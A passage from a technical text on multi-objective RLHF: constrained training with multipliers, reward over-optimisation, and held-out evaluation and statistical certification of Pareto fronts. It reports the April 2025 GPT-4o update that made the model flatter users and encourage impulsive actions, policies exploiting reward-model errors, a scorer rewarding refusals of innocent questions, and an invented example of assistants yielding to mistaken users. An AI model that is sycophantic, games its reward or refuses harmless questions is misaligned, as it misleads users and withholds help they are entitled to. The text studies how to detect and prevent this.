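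Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates the final policy and multipliers approach the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that some policy clears every threshold by a margin, that the rewards are bounded, that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability, and that the step sizes are suitable. It also assumes exact updates to a policy that can take any form. For a neural network, they prove only that training gets within some distance of the solution, which depends on the errors in the updates and on the minimum probability. Since long responses have tiny probabilities, that distance may be large in practice. Optimistic updates also can't help if no policy can meet all the thresholds, because the first assumption then fails.

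They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness with a safety constraint, deliberately using steps large enough to make ordinary multipliers unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint with competitive helpfulness, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. They tested both versions with the same reward and safety models used in training. The experiment doesn't show whether optimism helps when the steps are already small enough.

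Developers can try simpler remedies first, such as a smaller step size for the multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues found it useful to keep the multipliers within fixed bounds and update them with little or no momentum. With more momentum, a multiplier could stay high too long after the policy had met its constraint. They also measured violations from the rewards in each episode, because the network's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

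### When to stop raising each reward

Even a stable run can push a reward too far. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the reward value beyond which quality declines. They first found this point for each of their two rewards separately, then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and using that pair to set the thresholds led to better results.

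The point at which to stop raising one reward can depend on the level of the other. As an invented example, suppose quality is 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab, where a and b are the two rewards. If either reward stays at zero, quality peaks at 1.0 when the other reaches 1. Raising both to 1 also gives a quality of 1.0, while the best combination, a = b = 2/3, gives 1.33. If the last term were +ab, the best values would be above 1.

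In the most successful method Moskovitz and colleagues tested, the policy had to match each reward's threshold while staying as close as possible to the original model. If a reward rose past its threshold, its multiplier could become negative and push it back down. With thresholds 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With thresholds 10% too high, the policy again over-optimized the rewards and quality suffered. They also adjusted the thresholds within a single run, which saved computation but could end at a local optimum.

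This 2023 work covers only one small model and two rewards. Any such method also needs at least occasional measurements of the quality developers really care about.

Later work looks for over-optimization in individual responses instead of average rewards. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, judged quality with a stronger reward model than the one used in training. They classified a response as unsupported if it contained a token that a model of the reward training data would not produce at that point. The two reward models agreed on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses but only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common during training.

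Dai and colleagues criticise reward caps and KL penalties for also holding back good responses that the reward model can judge reliably. Their method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. In their experiments, it prevented this kind of over-optimisation better than the alternatives. But the reward model was wrong on about a quarter of supported comparisons, and a policy could exploit those errors. The method also doesn't detect bad behaviour that is common in the reward training data, so developers still need an independent quality measure.

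### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because its checks missed a change in behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try too hard to please users. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and memory sometimes made the effect worse. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*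 (2025).

Under the covariance law, changes that look harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.020 with the existing training signal, and each of two changes adds 0.015. Either change alone brings the covariance to −0.005, so sycophancy still falls, but both together bring it to +0.010, and sycophancy rises. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account includes no weights or reward curves.

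OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a test with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the test was not fully independent of the training because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

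The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

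## Measuring the Pareto front on held-out data

If developers compute a Pareto front with their training prompts and training scorers, it may only show how well the policies have adapted to both. OpenAI's user test of GPT-4o was likewise not fully independent of the training. *AutoBalance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that large networks can fit their training data perfectly, and so look both accurate and fair on it, yet do poorly on test data.

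### The procedure

Developers need separate prompts for training, validation and testing. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy for each of several widely spaced weightings or sets of thresholds. Checkpoints saved during the runs can serve as extra candidates.
2. Score every candidate on the validation prompts, and select those that no other candidate dominates.
3. Freeze the selection, together with the scorers, the thresholds and the sampling temperature.
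4. Score the selected policies once on the test prompts, and report all of them, including any that another selected policy now dominates.

Researchers should use the validation prompts for every choice, not just for choosing among finished policies. Lee and colleagues, for example, tuned the settings of two competing methods on one part of a dataset's test split and compared all the methods on another part. They also left out one step of a third method, Bone Soups, because its published code tunes that step on validation data that overlap with the training data.

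### Prompts, scorers and attributes

| Held out | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Gains that don't carry over to new prompts, and policies selected for lucky scores | Flaws in the scorers |
| Scorers | Gains that depend on one scorer's mistakes | Mistakes that the old and new scorers share |
| Attributes | Changes in behaviour that no training reward measures | Attributes that nobody thought to measure |

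Recent language-model papers mostly hold out prompts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) both plotted average rewards on 2,000 randomly chosen test prompts. Both scored responses with reward models for the task's own objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, apparently the same models that supplied the training rewards. These fronts show whether the gains carry over to new prompts, but not whether they hold under a different scorer. The test prompts may also cover a narrower range than real use. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) used every fourth test example and left out those longer than 512 tokens, so its fronts don't cover long conversations.

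Using a held-out scorer can reveal problems that new prompts can't. Lee and colleagues needed a second harmlessness scorer to discover that the first was rewarding refusals of innocent questions. Like the members of an ensemble, the two scorers should have different base models and training data. The new scorer also needs its own thresholds, set relative to the reference policy's average score. A common scale isn't needed to check dominance, which depends only on which policy scores higher.

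Held-out attributes are those that developers measure but don't train on, such as sycophancy or inventing sources. An attribute stays held out only as long as nobody uses it to choose between policies. If developers discard the most sycophantic checkpoint, they need new prompts, and preferably a new measure of sycophancy, to find out how sycophantic the remaining checkpoints are.

### Measuring what survives

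Suppose developers have selected three policies that behave like A, D and B in the cleaning-products example. These are their average helpfulness and safety:

| Policy | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1.00, 0.20) | (0.95, 0.30) |
| D | (0.60, 0.70) | (0.50, 0.25) |
| B | (0.20, 1.00) | (0.20, 0.90) |

On the test prompts, A is both more helpful and safer than D. Four measures describe how much of the front is left:

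- **Share still undominated.** Two of the three policies, A and B, survive.
- **Hypervolume.** Counted from (0, 0), the validation scores cover an area of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The test scores cover 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.405, or 72% as much.
- **Largest gap along the front.** This is the longest distance between neighbouring undominated policies. It grows from 0.64, between A and D, to 0.96, between A and B.
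- **Share meeting all thresholds.** If both thresholds are 0.5, D meets them on the validation prompts, but no policy does on the test prompts.

Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point from which it is measured. With that point at (0.2, 0.2), hypervolume falls from 0.20 on the validation front to 0.075 on the test front, or 38% of the validation value. Lee and colleagues place the point slightly below the worst score that any compared method gets on each reward. Adding a worse method would therefore raise the hypervolume of all the others, and developers can't compare hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points.

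The result also depends on whether policies may be mixed. If developers can pick one of the three at random for each prompt, the front includes the straight lines between their scores. The area is then 0.72 on the validation prompts and 0.63 on the test prompts, a smaller loss of 12.5%. An even mixture of A and B would average (0.575, 0.60) on the test prompts and meet both thresholds of 0.5. But developers who choose this mixture only after seeing the test scores should confirm it on new prompts, because they have used the test scores to select it.

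*Beyond Compromise* also reports the average distance from each point on a reference front to the nearest policy. Nobody knows the true front, so the paper builds the reference from the best results of all the methods it compares. This distance therefore doesn't show whether there is a region that every method misses.

Different measures can rank methods differently. Lee and colleagues tested their own method, MAESTRO, which trains one model that reads the desired weights in its prompt and practises most on the weights it serves worst. These are some of their results for summaries scored on quality and faithfulness, averaged over five training seeds:

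| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted score | Worst weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 |

The weighted score uses the weights given to the method. Panacea has the highest average but the lowest hypervolume and the lowest worst case, because it performs very well at some weightings and badly at others. For a developer who plans to deploy a single policy with known weights, the score at those weights matters most, even if another method has a better front overall.

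### Why recomputing the front misleads

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons against dropping the candidates that are dominated on the test prompts and reporting the hypervolume of the rest. The first is that the result is too optimistic. Developers choose a policy by its validation scores, so they might well deploy D, and leaving D out of the front hides how badly it does.

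The second reason is that the test data leak into the selection. A method could return as many policies as possible, and the winners would be whichever scored best on the test data. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and their test averages have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02. The policy with the highest average will appear about 0.05 better than it is.

Feurer and colleagues instead compute two fronts from the frozen selection. The optimistic front keeps the policies that no other selected policy dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front keeps those that don't dominate any other selected policy, so whenever one policy dominates another, it drops the better one. In the example, the optimistic front is A and B, with a hypervolume of 0.405, and the pessimistic front is D and B, with 0.255. The difference, 0.15, is the approximation gap. The gap is zero if no selected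 policy dominates another on the test data.

The demonstration used a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with 200 for validation and 200 for testing. It tuned a random forest classifier and a linear classifier by trying random settings and measuring precision and recall. The last column gives the pessimistic and optimistic hypervolumes.

| Classifier | Settings tried | Validation hypervolume | Test hypervolume |
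|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 | 0.566 | 0.565–0.583 |
| | 100 | 0.636 | 0.597–0.613 |
| | 200 | 0.643 | 0.606–0.627 |
| | 500 | 0.656 | 0.572–0.638 |
| Linear model | 50 | 0.580 | 0.597–0.599 |
| | 100 | 0.594 | 0.563–0.580 |
| | 200 | 0.633 | 0.586–0.599 |
| | 500 | 0.634 | 0.564–0.592 |

The validation hypervolume can only rise as the search goes on, but the test values can fall. Between 200 and 500 settings, both fell for the linear model, and the random forest's gap tripled to about 10% of its optimistic hypervolume.

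Feurer and colleagues call one method better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. By this rule, the linear model wins after 50 settings and the random forest wins after 200, but neither wins after 500 because their ranges overlap. They describe the comparison after 100 settings as undecided, but the figures in their table favour the random forest. A front with a higher hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate the other. After 200 settings, some linear models were still better than every random forest on precision or recall.

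This was a small demonstration on one dataset, chosen because its size makes the results noisy. If every policy loses the same amount on the test data, none becomes dominated and the gap is zero, so developers also need to compare the validation and test hypervolumes.

### How close the measured front is to the true one

Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, compare the front measured on a sample with the true front, the one we would measure with unlimited data. They assume that every measured average is within some error C of its true value, for all policies at once. They prove that for every policy on the true front, the measured front contains one that is at most 2C worse on every reward.

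The proof starts from the fact that some policy on the measured front scores at least as high as the truly optimal policy on every measured reward. If none did, the truly optimal policy would itself be on the measured front. For each reward, the two policies' measured averages can each be off by at most C, so the truly optimal policy's true average is at most 2C higher.

C is easy to estimate for a fixed list of policies. With 20 policies, two rewards between 0 and 1, and 2,000 prompts, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a C of 0.043 at 95% confidence. For every truly optimal policy, the measured front then contains a policy that matches it to within 0.086. The same C applies to every weighted sum of the rewards if the weights add up to 1, so developers can compare these policies under any number of weightings without weakening the guarantee.

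The measured front can also contain policies that are far from optimal. In general, Súkeník and Lampert can prove only that such a policy is at most 2C worse than any truly optimal one on at least one reward. It can be much worse on the others.

Suppose five policies are all correct 60% of the time, but their answers average 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. If brevity is the other objective, only the 100-word policy is Pareto optimal. With sampling error, the 500-word policy might measure 61% and the others 60% or less. Its accuracy is then off by only one percentage point, but that is enough to put it on the measured front with answers five times as long as they need to be. Súkeník and Lampert's counterexample has the same structure. They fit classifiers of increasing complexity to labels set by coin tosses, so the more complex ones look better on the sample but are not actually better.

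They also prove that the problem disappears under an extra condition on the shape of the true front, but they don't expect that condition to hold in most real cases. For one case where it doesn't, they recommend evaluating the measured front again on validation data. This helps because a policy that got onto the front by luck has to be lucky again to stay there. The 100-word policy is always on the front, so each of the longer ones has at most an even chance of remaining undominated on fresh prompts.

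### How many policies survive by chance

The share of policies still undominated means less as the number of rewards grows. Suppose 100 policies have independent random scores. With two rewards, we can sort them from highest to lowest on the first reward. The k-th policy is undominated only if it has the highest second reward among the first k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of undominated policies is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

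With three rewards, the k-th policy has to be undominated on the other two rewards among the first k policies. Repeating the argument gives about 14.3. The table continues the calculation, and adds the same figures for a smaller set of 20 policies:

| Rewards | Undominated among 100 | Undominated among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.6 (18%) |
| 3 | 14.3 | 7.3 (36%) |
| 4 | 27.9 | 11.0 (55%) |
| 5 | 43.9 | 14.2 (71%) |

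If 14 of 20 frozen policies are still undominated on the test prompts, that is strong evidence of a stable front when there are two rewards, but no better than chance when there are five. The result is also hard to distinguish from chance when the set of policies is very small. In the worked example, two of three policies stayed undominated, while random scores would leave 1.8 on average.

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives the number of rewards, d, at which almost none of n random policies is dominated by another. One random policy beats another on all d rewards with probability 1/2^d, and there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so dominated policies become rare once d reaches about 2.9 ln n. For 100 policies, this is about 13 rewards, and only about one policy would be dominated. A rubric could easily have 13 separately reported criteria. *What if we Increase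 the Number of Objectives?* (2021) found the same trend in random solutions to artificial optimisation problems.

The table is only a rough baseline because real rewards aren't independent. Positive correlations leave fewer policies undominated, and conflicts leave more. With many rewards, the share of policies that meet every threshold is a more useful measure than the share that are undominated, because it can't rise when a reward with its own threshold is added.

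Selecting policies by weighted sum finds fewer policies than checking dominance. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that in large random samples with two objectives, weighted sums can find only between half and five-sixths of the undominated points. The missing points are like C when only A, B and C are available, because a mixture of other points does at least as well. Developers who want a single policy rather than a mixture should therefore check dominance directly.

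### Sampling error

In the worked example, A dominates D on the test prompts only because its average safety is 0.05 higher. Suppose the difference between the two policies' safety scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 test prompts, the average difference has a standard error of 0.035, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.011, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Both policies should answer the same prompts, because differences in prompt difficulty would otherwise add noise.

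To see how sampling error affects the whole front, developers can draw a new set of the same size from the test prompts, with repeats allowed, and recompute all four measures. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much each measure varies.

This covers the choice of prompts but not the randomness of training. In Lee and colleagues' summary experiment, MAESTRO's hypervolume was 0.008 higher than that of Bone Soups, but its standard deviation across seeds was 0.111, so the two are effectively tied. For harmlessness and helpfulness on the BeaverTails prompts, the hypervolumes were 10.59 (standard deviation 0.22) and 9.48 (0.11), a clear difference.

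Splitting held-out data into validation and test sets also has a drawback, because each set is smaller than the two together. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes experiments in which holding out an additional set for selection made the selected models generalise worse. Developers can instead use all the held-out data for both selection and testing, and widen the error margins to allow for the selection. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) shows how to do this for a policy's whole distribution of scores rather than just its average. The method remains valid however developers made the selection.

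Whether this is better than splitting depends partly on how many prompts the split leaves for the final scoring. Suppose developers select 5 of 20 policies using 2,000 prompts and accept an error rate of 10%. If they keep half of the prompts for the final scoring, they can estimate the share of responses below any given score to within 3.9 percentage points. Reusing all 2,000 prompts for both steps gives a wider margin of 4.3 points. Reuse would be better only if the split left less than about 41% of the prompts for the final scoring. Both margins are too wide for measuring rare failures. An estimate that 1% of responses are dangerous, plus or minus 4 points, doesn't rule out a rate of 5%.

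### Certifying thresholds

Sampling error matters most for policies that barely meet a threshold, and training with multipliers tends to produce such policies. If a policy's true average equals the threshold, its measured average will fall short on about half of all test sets. Developers who want a guarantee therefore need a statistical test and a policy that clears the threshold by some margin.

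The test starts by assuming that the policy misses the threshold, and asks how surprising its measured average would then be. For a reward between 0 and 1, n test prompts and a measured average r̂ above the threshold b, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on that probability, known as a p-value:

p = exp(−2n·(r̂ − b)²)

A policy has to pass every threshold, so its overall p-value is the largest of the p-values for the individual thresholds. Suppose a policy averages 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.70 on safety, and both thresholds are 0.55. With 1,000 prompts, the largest p-value is 0.007, for helpfulness, so the policy passes at an error rate of 10%. With 200 prompts and the same averages, the p-value is 0.37, which is too high to conclude that the policy meets both thresholds.

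Testing many policies creates more chances of a false pass. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 prompts and a permitted error rate of 10%, a policy has to exceed each threshold by 0.034 if it is the only one tested, and by 0.074 if it is one of 6,480 candidates.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, avoid most of this cost by using the Pareto front to decide what to test:

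1. Split the held-out data into two parts.
2. On the first part, find the undominated candidates and order them by p-value, starting with the one that most clearly meets the thresholds.
3. On the second part, test the candidates in that order, and stop at the first one whose p-value is not below the permitted error rate.

The method certifies every candidate that passed before the stop. No further correction is necessary, because a false certificate requires the first bad candidate in the sequence to pass. That is a single test, already determined by the first part of the data. The guarantee also covers random mixtures of certified candidates. If the first candidate fails, the method certifies nothing.

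Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on five text-classification tasks. They sped up the language model BERT by skipping some input words, layers and attention heads, with 6,480 possible combinations of settings. They wanted to save as much computation as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy below a limit, which could be broken at most 10% of the time. Pareto Testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Choosing the settings that used the least computation while meeting the limit on the calibration data broke the limit more than 10% of the time. When the candidates are trained policies, each one takes a training run, so there will be far fewer of them and the method will save less.

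Testing all the thresholds together is important. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) describe a wireless network that must limit delays for two classes of users. Settings chosen by testing only the first limit broke the second in 83% of 100 runs, and settings chosen by testing only the second broke the first in 87%. Pareto Testing kept violations of both limits under control.

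The same work describes two successors. The first, reliability graph-based Pareto Testing, replaces the single sequence with a graph that places candidates expected to be more reliable ahead of others. If a candidate fails, the method skips everything that follows from it but continues along other branches. One test used 100 prompt templates for classifying film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the goal was to find short templates with an error rate of at most 20%. The graph, which was based partly on GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of which templates would work best, led to shorter certified templates than ordinary Pareto Testing. But its guarantee is weaker, because it limits the expected share of false certificates to 10% rather than limiting the probability of having any. Developers who deploy only the shortest certified template could therefore be deploying one that was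 falsely certified.

The second successor lets developers look at the results after every batch and stop early, which would invalidate ordinary p-values. It tracks the value of a bet that the policy meets its threshold. Suppose at most 10% of responses may be harmful. The value starts at 1, and each response multiplies it by 1 + μ·(0.1 − h), where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and μ is the size of the stake. If the true rate is above 10%, the value falls on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. With μ = 0.5, a harmless response multiplies the value by 1.05 and a harmful one by 0.55. A policy could reach 10 and pass after 48 harmless responses in a row, and each harmful response would mean about 12 more harmless ones were needed. With several policies, developers still have to correct for the number of tests.

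*MultiRisk* (2025) covers systems whose risks always fall as developers tighten a cutoff, such as a filter that blocks responses above a certain harm score. It relies on this property to avoid the multiple-testing correction, which it describes as too conservative. Training weights lack this property, because raising the weight on safety can sometimes make a policy less safe. The method is therefore better suited to filters added after training than to choosing among trained policies.

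These guarantees hold only for prompts from the same source as the test prompts and for the scorers used in the test. Developers should therefore repeat the test with a held-out scorer or human labels, even if they must use far fewer prompts.

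## Diagnosing the fault from the held-out front

Certifying that a policy meets its thresholds does not explain why other policies miss them, or whether the thresholds cover everything that matters. The shape of the held-out front gives some clues. Each clue can also have an innocent explanation, so developers need a follow-up test before they change the training:

| Fault | Sign on held-out data | Follow-up test | Innocent explanation to exclude |
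|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Ignoring one reward barely changes which policies dominate which | Retrain without that scorer and give its weight to the suspected copy | The policies all lie along one trade-off, or the prompts never put the requirement to the test |
| Conflict | Policies bunch at the ends of the front, and neither a policy nor a mixture meets all thresholds | Train for longer, from another starting point or with another combining rule | The runs were poorly optimised, or the weights were badly chosen |
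| Gap | Policies with the same rewards differ on an unscored attribute | Reward the attribute in one run and penalise it in another | Sampling error, or policies at different places on the front |

### An illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented. Developers use four rewards to train an assistant to answer factual questions. Correctness is the share of answers that are right, brevity is the share under 150 words, and two politeness scorers each give a score from 0 to 1. The developers want at least 0.70 on both correctness and brevity. They try five weight settings with three seeds each and test every policy on the same 1,000 held-out prompts.

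They also measure how often the assistant gives in when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, which no scorer rates. The last column gives the share of 400 further conversations in which this happens. The weights are listed in the order correctness, brevity, politeness 1, politeness 2.

| Weights | Seed | Correctness | Brevity | Politeness 1 | Politeness 2 | Gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
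| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| | 2 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| | 3 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| | 2 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| | 3 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| | 2 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| | 3 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
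| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| | 3 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| | 2 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| | 3 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

On the four rewards, 14 of the 15 policies are undominated, so the front looks healthy.

### Are the politeness scorers redundant?

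Across the 15 policies, the two politeness scores have a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because correctness and the first politeness score clearly measure different things and still have a correlation of 0.93. The policies differ mainly in length, and the longer answers happen to be more correct and more polite.

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation, which improves a whole population of candidate solutions at once, have a test based on dominance instead. Vázquez, Fernández Torres and colleagues (2017), in *MILP Method for Objective Reduction in Multi-objective Optimization*, explain the version that Brockhoff and Zitzler developed. A set of objectives is redundant if a smaller part of it gives exactly the same dominance relations between the solutions. If the relations change, an error δ measures by how much. When higher scores are better, it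 is

δ = the largest value of r_i(y) − r_i(x)

over every dropped objective i and every pair of solutions in which x scores at least as high as y on all the objectives kept. If no such difference is positive, δ is zero. Suppose one solution is better on two objectives and another is better on a third, by 0.4. Dropping either of the first two objectives changes nothing. Dropping the third makes the first solution appear to dominate the other, with an error of 0.4.

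Developers can then look for the smallest set of objectives whose error stays below a limit, or for the set of a given size with the smallest error. Vázquez and colleagues solve both problems with integer programming. Brockhoff and Zitzler's *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* applies the approach to the design of radar waveforms. With four scorers, developers can simply try every subset. For the 15 policies, some of the errors are:

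| Rewards dropped | δ |
|---|---|
| Politeness 2 | 0.01 |
| Both politeness scores | 0.01 |
| Correctness | 0.07 |
| Brevity | 0.63 |

The error from dropping the second politeness score is tiny, as expected for a copy. But the error is just as small when both politeness scores are dropped, and not much larger when correctness is dropped. Every run rewarded correctness and politeness, so the other scores are enough to rank these policies. A model trained without the correctness reward could still write polite but incorrect answers. Objective reduction therefore shows which rewards developers need to compare existing policies, but not which ones they need to train a new one.

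The method is still better than relying on correlations. Vázquez and colleagues point out that principal component analysis, which looks for redundancy in correlations, isn't guaranteed to preserve the dominance relations. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger, 2022) describes earlier work in which objectives that this analysis classed as redundant still contained information about trade-offs. But *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) found that selecting a subset is hard when the redundancy is implicit, meaning that the objectives overlap as a group but no single one is obviously redundant.

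### Retraining without one scorer

To find out whether training needs the second politeness scorer, the developers have to retrain without it. They raise the weight on the first scorer from 1 to 2, so that politeness counts as much as before, and repeat the runs. They then score the new policies on all four original rewards. If the second politeness score falls while the other three stay the same, the removed scorer was contributing something.

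Variation between seeds makes small changes hard to detect. With weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds. The difference between two three-seed averages then has a standard error of about 0.008, so a shift of less than 0.02 could easily be chance.

Hypervolume alone can also miss a change. *One Model for All* (2026) removed parts of the training objective for a model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Removing the part that raises the rewards lowered hypervolume, but the damage from removing the part that makes the model follow the requested trade-off appeared in how well the trade-offs obtained matched those requested.

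An unchanged front may also mean that the requirement was inactive. If none of the held-out prompts provokes a rude answer, removing both politeness scorers might change nothing. The developers should therefore include prompts from hostile or impatient users.

An easier check is to test whether the scorers still rank the trained policies' responses similarly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each selected the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half of the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's answers. Their rankings also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

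Besides held-out prompts, this check therefore needs responses from policies that training has pushed towards high scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared a judge from the same family as the training judge with a judge from another family. Before training, on about a quarter of the physician-written criteria, the first judge passed answers that the second failed. After training on a weighted sum, this happened on nearly half of them.

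If the two politeness scorers diverge in this way, the developers should average their scores rather than delete one scorer. If they still agree, human ratings can show whether they share a flaw.

### Is the conflict real?

No policy in the example has a brevity score between 0.41 and 0.84, and none reaches 0.70 on both correctness and brevity. That empty range proves little, because developers could fill it by choosing at random between a long-winded policy and a brief one. More importantly, no such mixture would meet both thresholds. With weights of two-thirds on correctness and one-third on brevity, the best of the 15 policies averages 0.653. A mixture can't average more than that, and meeting both thresholds requires at least 0.70.

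That result covers only these 15 policies, and at least one of them is poorly optimised. A simple check is to score every policy with every setting's weights, since a policy should be among the best at the weighting it was trained for. With equal weights, the four rewards add up to 2.99 for seeds 2 and 3 but only 2.90 for seed 1. Seed 1 therefore reached a worse solution to its own training problem, so its position doesn't reflect the trade-off its weights specified.

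Training on one reward alone shows how much the other rewards lower its score. Lu and Jiang did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics problems. Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only reward, and at 0.359 when they added conciseness and clarity in a weighted sum. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the first case and 0.141 in the second, so unstable training explains only part of the gap between the final scores. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest was avoidable, because a model trained only for accuracy is free to write long answers. Putting far more weight on accuracy during the run raised accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859.

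One new policy that is better on both rewards is enough to prove that the old front was not a real limit. The opposite is harder to establish, since a better policy may always exist that nobody has found. Repeated failures with different methods are evidence of a real trade-off, especially if the methods differ in ways that have helped elsewhere:

- **Length of training.** Eisenstein and colleagues warn that a policy partway through a run may be under-optimised. Longer training can find another policy with the same KL divergence from the starting model and a higher reward.
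- **Order.** When Huang and colleagues trained for safety and helpfulness one after the other instead of together, the helpfulness win rate was at most 46%, compared with about 54%. The harmless rate was above 97% either way.
- **Optimiser.** *MAdam* (2026) changed only the optimiser for networks that read two digits in one image. With one method for learning the front, accuracy on both digits improved at every weighting, and hypervolume rose from 0.902 to 0.918. With another method, results improved in the middle of the front but one digit got worse at each extreme.
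- **Combining rule.** *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents to be accurate while using tools efficiently. Replacing its ranking by dominance with ordinary group-relative advantages made the agents worse at both.

Developers should also try more weightings before concluding that the objectives are at fault, since a well-tuned weighted sum often matches more complex methods, as *AutoScale* (2025) notes.

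Results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* show that a 4-billion-parameter model can do well on both appropriateness and coverage. Fine-tuning the model on example responses, without reinforcement learning, raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3. Its coverage was 35.1, about the same as the 34.7 it reached through reinforcement learning with ProRubric. The paper attributes ProRubric's loss of appropriateness, compared with the untrained model, to a Pareto trade-off with coverage, but the fine-tuning scores indicate that reinforcement learning had failed to find a policy that does well on both. There may still be a trade-off with other abilities, because the fine-tuned model's score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

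In the illustrative case, the developers could give the brevity reward only to correct answers, and start some runs from the brief policies and others from the long-winded ones. They can then compare each new policy's weighted average with the old best of 0.653. A policy with 0.72 on correctness and 0.71 on brevity would average 0.717 and prove that the thresholds are compatible. If all the new runs stay near 0.65, the developers should probably lower a threshold.

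### What a good front can't rule out

With weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the three seeds have nearly the same rewards, but they give in to mistaken users 12%, 34% and 15% of the time. Before calling this a gap, the developers should check that the seeds are at the same point on the front. With equal weights, seed 1 is at a different point, so only seeds 2 and 3 are comparable, and they give in 17% and 33% of the time. With 400 conversations per seed, that difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

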